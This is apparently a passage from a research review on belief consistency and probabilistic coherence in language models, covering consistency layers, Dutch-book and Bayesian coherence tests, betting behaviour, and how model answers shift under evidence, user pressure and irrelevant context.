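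| Repair without naming the conflicting answers | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| Repair with the conflicting answers named | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.4 |

Most of the gain came from the check itself. The full system took about 1.5 times as long as direct answering, and a majority vote over 20 samples took more than 2.5 times as long.

Consistency rose much more than accuracy, partly because the method as described tests only whether the answers can all be true together. If the premises don't specify where Meeting B takes place, labelling b as implied is wrong, but the label passes because nothing contradicts b. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would also pass. The solver could catch the wrong label by testing whether the premises and not-b can both be true, since the premises imply b only if they can't.

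Translation into formulas is another weak point. In a manual check, 91 to 95% of the model's formulas were correct, depending on the subject. Salla and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect formulas can produce false verdicts in either direction. The system matches names by comparing their text and detects negation partly by looking for keywords, so a reworded question could fail to be connected to the original, as in BeliefBank.

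### Finding a conflict without formulas

QXR, the system with which He and colleagues repair sets of claims, relies on a language model's judgements instead of formulas. Suppose there are eight claims, and claims 2, 5 and 7 cannot all be true:

1. The model judges all eight claims inconsistent.
2. The program keeps claims 5 to 8 in every test and removes parts of the other half. It finds that, of claims 1 to 4, only claim 2 is needed for the conflict.
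3. It then keeps claim 2 and searches claims 5 to 8 in the same way, which leaves claims 5 and 7.
4. It deletes one of the three claims and asks the model about the remaining seven. If they are still inconsistent, it repeats the search.

Checking each half separately would have missed the conflict, because claims 1 to 4 are consistent with each other and so are claims 5 to 8. The search also takes few yes/no judgements, and the number QXR needs grows only slowly with the number of claims. Any method that relies on such judgements needs at least 18 in the worst case to find one conflicting triple among the 161,700 in 100 claims.

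QXR doesn't determine which of the conflicting claims is false. In the reported tests, all the claims formed a single group, so each round found one conflict and, according to the printed algorithm, used a fixed tie-break to choose a claim to delete. If claims 2, 5 and 7 conflict and so do claims 5 and 8, the program might delete 2 and then 8, although deleting 5 would have resolved both conflicts. He and colleagues accept any smallest possible set of deletions as correct, so their scores measure whether the remaining claims are consistent, not whether they are true. They suggest setting a lower penalty for deleting unreliable claims, as BeliefBank does for uncertain answers.

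QXR gained most on the Wikipedia claims, where every planted conflict was between just two claims. A pairwise method could in principle have found these conflicts, but He and colleagues did not run one, partly because 30 claims require 435 comparisons. The large gains therefore show that QXR does better than a single request for the whole set, but not that it finds conflicts pairwise checks miss.

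Results were more mixed on passages retrieved by a search system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 85.4% of the passages it should have kept, up from 81.4% with a single request. But the share of its kept passages that it should have kept fell from 96.2% to 88.7%, so its overall score dropped slightly. Four other models improved their overall scores.

He and colleagues warn that a model's judgements may be noisy and depend on the prompt. If the model wrongly calls a consistent group inconsistent, QXR will search for a conflict that isn't there and delete a sound claim. They tested different prompts only for the single-request method. With one prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 87.6% of the claims that should have stayed, and with another, 47.5%, although both prompts asked for a list of mutually consistent facts. The second may also have involved repeated sampling, since it is labelled "self-consistency". Nobody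 has reported how much QXR's own results change when its question is reworded.

### Missing statements and rules with exceptions

Even a perfect solver can't find a contradiction if one of the statements, or the rule that connects them, is missing, as in REFLEX's mistake about the lung. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that a model might write a correct proof and then reject it when separately asked to check it. A solver can't detect this contradiction unless someone asks the model for the check.

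The model's own connections between beliefs may not help much. Hase and colleagues changed a model's answers one at a time by adjusting its weights and recorded which other answers changed. They saw no logical pattern in these changes. On the dataset with the viper statements, when changing A altered B and changing B altered C, changing A altered C only 24% of the time.

A rule can also misstate how two sentences are related. The negation of "All birds fly" is "Some birds do not fly". If a program writes "No birds fly" instead, both sentences are false, and a rule requiring exactly one to be true forces an error. Negative questions can also be leading. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that "Is it not probable that ...?" can sound like a request for agreement.

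Even a correctly written "not" can have several meanings. If a timetable lists no train at 3:15, a traveller concludes that there isn't one, but the absence of a disease from a patient's notes doesn't show that the patient doesn't have it. A consistency layer that assumes one reading everywhere may report contradictions that aren't there. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, told models which reading of negation to use. The best open model followed the instruction 59 to 74% of the time, depending on the reading, while two frontier models scored 100% on the main test.

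Everyday generalisations are even harder to check with rules. In classical logic, "If the match is struck, it will light" implies "If the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". Cheng and colleagues present this as a rule that conditional reasoning should follow. But people who accept the first sentence usually assume that the match is dry, and they would reject the second. A consistency layer that enforced the rule would treat this sensible pair of answers as an error.

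Penalizing violations of the rule that birds fly, instead of making the rule strict, only partly helps. Suppose a model answers that a penguin is a bird (confidence 0.9) and doesn't fly (0.8). With a penalty of 0.7, the solver breaks the rule and keeps both correct answers. But if the model gives the same answers about a swallow, with the same confidences, the solver also keeps the wrong answer that swallows don't fly. Raising the penalty to 0.85 corrects the swallow answer but changes the penguin answer to say that penguins fly. No single penalty works for both, because the solver receives identical numbers. It needs more rules to exempt penguins, ostriches, kiwis and birds with broken wings.

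## Can a model's probabilities and bets be made coherent?

A lottery has 100 tickets, and exactly one will win. A model gives a probability of 0.99 to "Ticket 1 loses" and to the same statement about every other ticket. These probabilities are coherent, since the chances of winning add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1. But if the model has to answer true or false, it will presumably answer "true" to each statement. Together these answers imply that no ticket wins, which contradicts the fact that one will. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox.

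A consistency layer that works only with true and false would make these answers consistent by declaring an arbitrary ticket the winner. Suppose rejecting any of the 100 statements carries a penalty of 0.99, and breaking the rule that one ticket wins carries a penalty of 5. The layer would then minimize the total penalty by rejecting one statement. If a rewording lowered the model's confidence in "Ticket 37 loses" to 0.98, the layer would pick ticket 37 as the winner, although the model still gave it only a 2% chance. Accepting only statements with a probability above 0.999 wouldn't help, because the same paradox arises in a lottery with 2,000 tickets.

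For uncertain statements, checking the probabilities themselves makes more sense. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms and Bayes' rule.

### Two ways to test coherence

Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.60 and no rain a probability of 0.55. Each probability serves as the price at which the model would buy or sell a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. A trader who sells the model both contracts receives 1.15 and pays out 1 whether or not it rains, for a certain gain of 0.15. If the two probabilities had added up to 0.90, the trader could have bought both contracts from the model and gained 0.10.

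A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities break an axiom, provided that the model would trade at the prices they imply. They build such bets from questions about future events. For example, a new Spider-Man film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than to score at least 90%. They ask the questions in separate chats and then in a single chat, which is the easier test because the model can make its new numbers fit the earlier ones.

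The second test concerns new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a probability of 0.3 of having a disease, and says that a certain test comes back positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. After a positive result, Bayes' rule requires

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38 = 0.63

If the model answers 0.45, its numbers are incoherent, though the calculation doesn't show which of them is wrong. The overall probability of a positive result is 0.38 by the law of total probability, so the model should also give that number when asked for it directly.

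Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several coherence tests.

### Errors that cancel out

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

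Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

The results follow a pattern also seen in human subjects. Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms, like Z₁, average close to zero. Sums with one extra positive term, like Z₃, are too high, and those with two extra are even further off.

This pattern would arise if a model started from coherent probabilities but moved each one towards 0.5. Suppose it reports 0.8θ + 0.1 instead of θ. If the coherent values in Z₃ are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the answers are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and Z₃ is 0.10 instead of 0. In Z₁, the four added amounts of 0.1 cancel. A model can also pass the rain test with every answer distorted, because 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.58 and 0.42, which still add up to 1.

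Zhu and Griffiths prefer an explanation of this kind, in which the model combines information about an event with a general prior, but they concede that their data don't rule out another based on random noise. Larger models came closer to zero, but none reached it. Errors in opposite directions for different events can also cancel out in these averages.

### Updating on evidence

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) applied the Bayes test to seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 767 patient records. They showed each model a random part of a patient's measurements and read the probability of diabetes from a one-letter answer, T or F. They then revealed the remaining measurements and read the probability again. They used the first probability and the model's own likelihoods to calculate what the second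 should have been.

They report an average gap of up to 30 percentage points. Their detailed figures are mean squared gaps, which range from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B to about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The square roots of these are 24 and 50 points, which is compatible with the reported average because squaring gives large gaps more weight. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability stated after seeing all the measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than the one stated before.

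These gaps may be large partly because of how Pal and colleagues measured the models' beliefs. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, a change of letter moves its measured belief by almost 100 points. The likelihoods are also hard to state because any exact combination of age, weight and blood pressure is improbable with or without diabetes. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor methods of extracting confidence may have caused some of the inconsistencies.

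*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports more favourable results. It scores a model by the correlation between its actual updates and the updates its own probabilities require, and this score rose strongly with the logarithm of parameter count (r = 0.906). But correlation ignores scale, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score. A large model could therefore do well on this measure and still show large gaps on the other measure.

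The result also depends on where and when the belief is measured. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same correlation to games with hidden information. In early rounds, beliefs read from inside the model followed Bayes' rule much more closely than its stated beliefs, and both followed it less closely as the games went on. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared two models with human subjects in a doctor-or-nurse scenario. The models' posteriors were close to those implied by their own numbers, but changing the order of the questions shifted the posteriors substantially.

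These studies compare a model with itself. A 2026 study by Chen and colleagues did too; according to Filbry and colleagues, it used the model's own priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses. Filbry and colleagues added a test in which the researcher supplies the probabilities. Their ProteinWorld environment contains invented classes of protein and experiments with known probabilities, and the model has to work out which class a sample belongs to. Without reasoning, models broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct posterior exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more observations. With access to code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Current models can evidently do the calculation, but this test doesn't show whether their own priors and likelihoods agree with their conclusions.

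### Incoherence in current models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability. One item asks whether a textile plant will close. The model sees reports from three sources, along with records of how often the sources were right before, and one of them, a gazette, may be careful or careless. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that the gazette is careful and that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct values satisfy

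0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

If a model got all the parts right but answered 0.38 when asked directly, the gap would be about 7 percentage points. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, subtracting the logit of the calculated answer from the logit of the direct one, which gives 0.32 here.

To see whether the gaps survived rewording, Potash asked some questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Gaps of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 would suggest a lasting incoherence, while gaps of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 would look like noise around zero. The size of the lasting part is

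√(average of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3)

where r̄ᵢ is the average gap for question i over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings. The subtraction removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers.

| Model | Average gap | Lasting gap | Variation between wordings (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
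| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The last two columns come from a smaller set of questions and give large gaps more weight, so their values can be compared between models but not with the first column. The lasting gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

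For the two best models, the average gap is less than 2 percentage points. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but more of Gemini's gap persists across wordings. Averaging several wordings would bring GLM's numbers closer together but would leave much of Gemini's incoherence in place. A fixed correction wouldn't remove Gemini's incoherence either, because the gaps differ in size and direction from question to question.

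Potash tested each wording only once per model, so the last column mixes the effect of rewording with random variation. The rewording was also slight. It changed only the opening words and, as in Smolin and Wilder's test, kept the description of the evidence the same.

The gaps were smallest when the records stated every probability and the task was a simple calculation. They were largest when the evidence was verbal ("usually", "almost always") and the claim had several linked parts, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning about the same question made no detectable difference. This is consistent with the benefit Filbry and colleagues found, because they compared models with and without reasoning, while all of Potash's models reasoned.

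A large gap is also a useful warning of error, because we can calculate it without knowing the truth. Depending on the model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of answers with a gap of at most 0.1. Part of this follows from arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

### Bets against the stated probability

A model's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still have little to do with what it does. Pal and colleagues asked their seven models for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet part of $100. If a model's probability for yes, p, is above the market's probability, m, it should bet on yes. If p is below m, it should bet on no. In the version of the task that rewards steady growth of capital, the right share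 to bet on yes is (p − m)/(1 − m). With p = 0.554 and m = 0.454, that is 18.3%.

Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side in most cases. The stronger models could work out correct bets, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount on a fair coin when the market probability was 0.25 or 0.75. The bets also weren't random, since their direction stayed the same in 85 to 90% of cases when the payoff rule changed.

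The models may have acted on a different belief from the one Pal and colleagues measured. For the bets, Pal and colleagues told the models to form an estimate first and let them reason, but one of the two ways of measuring belief allowed only a single-letter answer. When Smolin and Wilder had models reason before every answer, the strongest ones acted largely on one degree of belief. The Metaculus prompt that Pal and colleagues print also has only one worked example, in which the right bet is on yes, and this may have nudged the models toward yes. The coin-toss prompt has an example for each side. Finally, if a stated probability is close to the market's, a tiny shift reverses the correct bet. Pal and colleagues suggest having a model state its probability before it acts.

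### Making the numbers agree

The simplest way to enforce coherence through prompting is to ask the model for the component probabilities and calculate the answer outside the model, so that the result obeys the chosen rule. In the diabetes test, the calculated posterior predicted the diagnosis better than the stated one for every model except GPT-4o. Potash found less benefit with current models. The calculated probability was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49% of cases, and it lowered the average error for three models, by at most 0.07.

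ArbitrageForecaster, the layer that Paleka and colleagues built, instead adjusts all the related answers together. It imagines a trader dealing with a market that opens at the model's probabilities and moves its prices as the trader buys. The incoherence is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For a statement with probability a whose negation has probability b, this is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

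The rain forecasts of 0.60 and 0.55 give V = 0.023. The profit is smaller than 0.15 because the prices move against the trader. The measure also gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. The forecast pairs 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.89 and 0.01, both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10, but V is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

The trader's final prices are coherent, and the layer uses them as corrected forecasts. In the rain example, they are 0.526 and 0.474. To answer a question, the layer generates related questions, prompts the model with each one, finds the coherent prices and returns the price for the original question.

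The layer's answers can still disagree with each other. If a question and two successive rewordings get probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the layer answers the original with the average of the first two, about 0.55, and the first rewording with the average of the last two, about 0.65. Applying the layer repeatedly to its own output narrows the difference. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini after four rounds. The "and" check requires, among other things, that "A and B" is no more probable than either A or B alone. The Brier score here is the average squared error, so lower is better.

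| Rule enforced | Failed negation checks | Failed rewording checks | Failed "and" checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 27% | 20% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 65% | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 44% | 3% | 12% | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 6% | 2% | 39% | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 53% | 18% | 5% | 0.173 |

Enforcing the negation rule more than tripled the failures on the "and" check and made the forecasts less accurate. Perhaps the model misjudged the negations of long compound questions, and the layer spread those errors to the original answers. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gains on rules they didn't enforce. Enforcing total probability did reduce the average violation on all ten of their checks, though a larger share of negation checks failed. They tried only a few combinations on one small model.

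Making prices coherent guarantees a better total score across a group of related questions, but not a better score on each one. Suppose the layer lowers the forecast for rain from 0.60 to 0.526 and the forecast for no rain from 0.55 to 0.474. If it rains, the first forecast's logarithmic score worsens by 0.132 and the second's improves by 0.155, so the pair gains 0.023. The pair gains the same amount if it stays dry. However, the layer returns only one of the two forecasts, which may be the one that got worse.

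More coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. But this compares different models, and better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate.

Enforcing all ten rules takes 49 calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimate that with GPT-4o-mini, the cost per question is about $0.02 for one round and $2,500 for four.

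### Does a language model have to be coherent?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, ask whether language models are subject to a standard of coherence at all. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is not, because its internal states aren't beliefs. In their view, a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the states of such a model are defective only if they predict text badly, even though they may represent the world.

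They don't extend this conclusion to all models, because they think coherence norms do apply to some. Training with human feedback can reward truthful answers, and they argue that representing the truth can then become part of the function of the model's internal states. A sceptic could answer that human raters reward answers they find convincing, whether or not those answers are true.

People who rely on a model's numbers have a reason to want them to be coherent, whether or not the model has beliefs. If a company buys weather contracts at the model's prices, a customer who sells it both contracts, at 0.60 and 0.55, gains 0.15 for certain, and the company loses the same amount. Outside a market, a person who wants a particular answer could ask for a probability both directly and in parts, then report whichever figure suits them.

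This argument supports correcting the numbers that people use, which a program can do without determining what the model believes. Rescaling the two prices to 0.52 and 0.48 removes the guaranteed loss. But if it rains on only 20% of such days, the company will still lose an average of 0.32 per rain contract it buys.

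## What about inconsistency over a conversation or between value judgements?

A language model receives new information during a conversation, so it can answer the same question differently at two points and be justified both times. Similarly, a doctor who suspects a virus in the morning and a bacterial infection in the afternoon has not contradicted herself if a lab result arrived in between. The model's change of answer is justified if the new information bears on the question strongly enough. If nothing relevant arrived, the two answers are inconsistent.

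BeliefBank cannot draw this distinction because its solver treats all stored answers as claims about one unchanging world, and its feedback places earlier answers before a new question without recording why the model gave them. For value judgements, there is also no agreed list of rules from which to build a consistency layer. Nearly everyone accepts that no bird is a fish, but people disagree about when a lie is permissible.

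### Separating evidence from pressure

Evidence and pressure can push an answer in the same direction, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed it. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, added each with and without the other. In one of their 36 scenarios, a model judges whether a patient should receive antibiotics for respiratory symptoms that fit either a virus or bacteria. The evidence is a laboratory culture that grows harmful bacteria, and the pressure is a message from the clinic director, who expects a prescription before the holiday closure.

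Each addition has a control of similar form. The control for the culture is a provisional plan to prescribe antibiotics, with no medical finding. In the control for the director's demand, the director only asks to hear the outcome. Without these controls, a model that was reacting to another mention of antibiotics might seem to be responding to evidence.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities, in percent, that the patient should receive antibiotics:

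| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 40 | 55 |
| New evidence | 80 | 85 |

Evidence raises the probability by 40 points without pressure and by 30 with it, an average of 35. Pressure raises it by 15 points without evidence and by 5 with it, an average of 10. A tester who saw only the rise from 40% with neither to 85% with both could not tell how much of it was justified.

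Guo and Cui ran all 36 scenarios on two small open models. They asked each model for a probability, a choice (oppose, uncertain or support) and a recommended action on a five-level scale. For choices and actions, the effect is the share of comparisons in which the response moved towards the favoured conclusion minus the share in which it moved away, so it runs from −1 to 1. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

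| Model and format | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, probability (points) | 5.6 (−2.1 to 10.1) | 0.6 (−2.6 to 3.6) |
| Qwen3-8B, choice | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.51) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) |
| Qwen3-8B, action | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.30) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability (points) | 0.6 (−7.8 to 9.0) | −8.6 (−13.8 to −3.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
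| Llama 3.1 8B, action | 0.07 (−0.10 to 0.24) | −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.08) |

Both models' choices changed more in response to the evidence than to the pressure. Qwen's recommended actions followed the pressure but did not clearly respond to the evidence. Llama's probabilities moved away from what the person applying the pressure wanted.

Llama's average response to evidence is close to zero because its updates in the wrong direction cancel those in the right direction. It often gave a statement a higher probability when the evidence counted against it. These probabilities may have reflected how strong the evidence was. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, made a similar error when Guo and Cui put "It is not the case that" before the statement. Its probabilities moved in the wrong direction until the prompt specified which proposition the number referred to.

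The results also depend on how the models generate their answers. In a separate analysis of Qwen on the same scenarios, the effect of evidence on actions is 0.56 instead of −0.04. Different sampling settings probably explain this, since some differences between Qwen and Llama shrank or reversed when both used the same settings.

Telling Gemma to resist pressure made it move partly against the pressure. Its average shift in the requested direction fell by 9.0 points, but the average size of its shifts in either direction grew by 6.7 points. *DialDefer* (2026) reports a similar result, in which attempts to make models less deferential made them too sceptical. Gemma did better when the instruction also told it to update on new evidence, and its response to evidence under pressure then grew by 23.5 points.

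Outside such a test, evidence and pressure are harder to tell apart. If the director were a lung specialist who had examined the patient, her opinion would itself be evidence. Guo and Cui screened their messages to exclude relevant facts, but a layer for real conversations would need a way to weight each speaker's opinion.

### Asking the same question again

A user can also apply pressure without giving any reason. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions and then sent the same short reply nine times. The table shows how far accuracy on maths problems fell from the first answer to its lowest point.

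| Reply | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% to 24.6% | 40.7% to 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% to 26.8% | 41.4% to 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% to 19.1% | 41.0% to 29.1% |

When they repeated the question without these phrases, Gemini's accuracy varied by at most 2.8 points, so the phrases probably caused most of the decline.

In a second experiment, each of five replies combined the challenge phrase with a new rewording of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 81.6% to 72.5% after "Think again" and from 80.4% to 50.0% after "You are wrong". GPT-4o, tested on MMLU, lost 2.5 and 5.4 points respectively. These figures don't isolate the effect of rewording, because every reworded question came with a challenge. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, adding the rewording reduced the average estimated long-run loss from 12.0 points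 to 4.0. Restating the question may lead a model to solve it again instead of reacting to the challenge.

The long-run estimate comes from a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If a right answer becomes wrong with probability a at each reply, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability b, accuracy settles at b/(a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, that is 33%. About 13% of the answers still switch at every reply after that, half in each direction, so many answers can change while accuracy stays the same. Switching can also raise accuracy. On a very hard exam, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained about 2 points, which random changes from wrong guesses could explain.

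### Which answers should a model defend?

Changing an answer after an objection isn't always a mistake. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer, and its users object to 80% of wrong answers but also to 20% of right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right is

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

so the model should reconsider. If it had been 95% sure, the probability would only fall to 0.83, and it should keep its answer.

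How often a model should give way to its users therefore depends on how reliable they are. However reliable they are, the model should on average defend its confident answers at least as often as its doubtful ones. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls such models "belief-consistent".

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions about code, facts, science and arithmetic. They told each model that its answer was incorrect and recorded whether it kept the answer. They measured its confidence separately, from token probabilities and, for the open models, from repeated samples. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model keeps its answers more often the more confident it is, and −1 if it does the opposite.

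Scores were moderately positive. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini clearly scored highest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did no better than much smaller open models. Because the score uses only ranks, a model that keeps 90% of its doubtful answers and 92% of its confident ones can score as well as one that keeps 10% of its doubtful answers and 90% of its confident ones.

Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found two opposing biases in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models became more confident in an answer once they had chosen it, which made them less likely to change it. But they also gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, which Bayes' rule does not justify. Correcting only one of these biases could leave a model too reluctant or too ready to change its answers, and so might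 make them worse.

In the persuasion tests of *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that stated lower confidence at the start were more likely to change their answers. But having to state their confidence in each round also made some models more resistant to persuasion and others less.

### Changes without a challenge

When a model reasons in writing, its belief should develop in step with the text it writes. This is hard to test with ordinary questions, because a weak model may change its answer through a simple mistake. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, therefore wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so that only a mismatch between the model's earlier and later beliefs counts as an error. For example, a question might ask for a city on the Danube and list four cities that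 are all on the river. They found that greater size alone did not make models more consistent.

Some commitments never appear in the text. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests this with a game in which one model secretly picks a number from a list and another asks questions about it. A verifier then checks whether the answers contradict each other, such as by putting the number below 5 and later above 5, or imply a number outside the permitted range.

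A model can pass this check without ever picking a number, by improvising answers that all fit at least one number. Unless it writes the number down in hidden notes, it has to arrive at the same number again from the text of the conversation at every turn. A researcher could test whether it does by stopping the game halfway, asking for the number in several copies of the conversation, and comparing the replies. A consistency layer could solve the problem by storing the number and adding it to every prompt.

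### What a layer for conversations would need

For ordinary conversations, the layer would have to store a number and also record when the model gave each answer and what evidence it had at the time. The table continues the antibiotics example with invented answers.

| Turn | New information | Kind | Should the patient get antibiotics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The symptoms fit a virus or bacteria | evidence | uncertain |
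| 2 | The director wants a prescription today | pressure | yes |
| 3 | The culture grows harmful bacteria | evidence | yes |

Suppose the layer has a rule that two answers conflict if they differ and the model had the same evidence for both. The layer would then change the answer at turn 2 back to "uncertain" and accept the "yes" at turn 3. But the rule would miss a switch from "yes" to "no" at turn 3 that went against the evidence. To catch that error, the layer would need an estimate of which way, and roughly how far, each piece of evidence should move the answer. It would also need a way to decide whether a message counts as evidence, and a language model used for this could be open to the same pressure.

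No published system appears to combine these parts. The story-reading system described earlier replaces old facts as events unfold, but it takes every sentence of the story as true. The *Truth for Believable AI* prototype logs its revisions, which would help here if the log also included the evidence for each one. For testing such a layer, *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) offers logic problems in which later turns add information or withdraw earlier statements.

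A simpler approach is to remind the model how confident it was. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Confidence-Aware Response Generation, which uses the model's confidence scores while it writes its replies. They report more stable answers with no loss of accuracy. But *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the method failed for reasoning models, whose confidence barely predicted whether they were right (an AUROC of 0.57). Random confidence scores worked better than the measured ones. A confidence score also doesn't measure whether a later message contains good evidence, so a model that relied on the score too heavily might ignore a real correction.

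### Unfamiliar material in the context

A model's answers can change even when the text added to the prompt neither challenges them nor bears on the question. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that a model could answer a factual question the same way every time and still stop giving that answer under mild interference from the context. Repeating the question without added context would not reveal this weakness.

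*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* measured such changes in 21 open models, with a method called P-StaT. The prompt contains 100 statements, followed by a true statement that the model must classify as true, false or neither. In some tests, all 100 statements come from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". In others, they use made-up names that no model is likely to have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

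The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the model accepted without the added text but no longer accepts with it. The table gives the median across models.

| Added statements | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up names that resemble real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Made-up names that resemble fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Fiction, only statements true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

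None of this material bears on whether Surat is in India, but a model that retracts that statement may still be responding sensibly to the prompt. After 100 sentences about places that don't exist, "neither true nor false" could look like the expected answer, and P-StaT counts it as a retraction. Many retractions also involved ambiguous statements, such as one that places Lima in the United States, which is true of the Lima in Ohio but not of the better-known one in Peru.

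The study also used probes on the models' activations, and the probes' retraction rates stayed below 0.08. This doesn't show that the internal belief stays the same while the answer changes, because the researchers ran the probes on each true statement without the 100 others in front of it. They simulated the new context by retraining the probes with the added statements labelled as true, so the activations never changed. A fair comparison would use activations recorded with the added text in the prompt.

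### Graded belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, ask how well a belief holds up alongside the other things a model accepts or leaves open. A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same probability. If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less secure. They define the stability of a belief P as

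γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

where x stands for each other statement in the same domain that the model does not reject. The threshold t is the lowest probability the model gives to anything it believes. If there are five such statements, and the probability of P given each is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, then with t = 0.4 the stability is 4/5, or 0.8.

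Dies and colleagues obtained these probabilities from the model's activations. They used one probe to classify each statement as true, false or neither, which determined what the model believes and what it leaves open. For every pair, they then gave the model the sentence "Given x, P" and used another probe to read a probability that the sentence is true.

This method applies trained probes to the model's activations instead of asking it a question and using its written answer. Dies and colleagues chose it because prompted judgements depend on wording and context and may be poorly calibrated. But the model still has to process the words "Given x, P", so a different phrasing might give a different number. The method also needs labelled examples to train the probes and access to the activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

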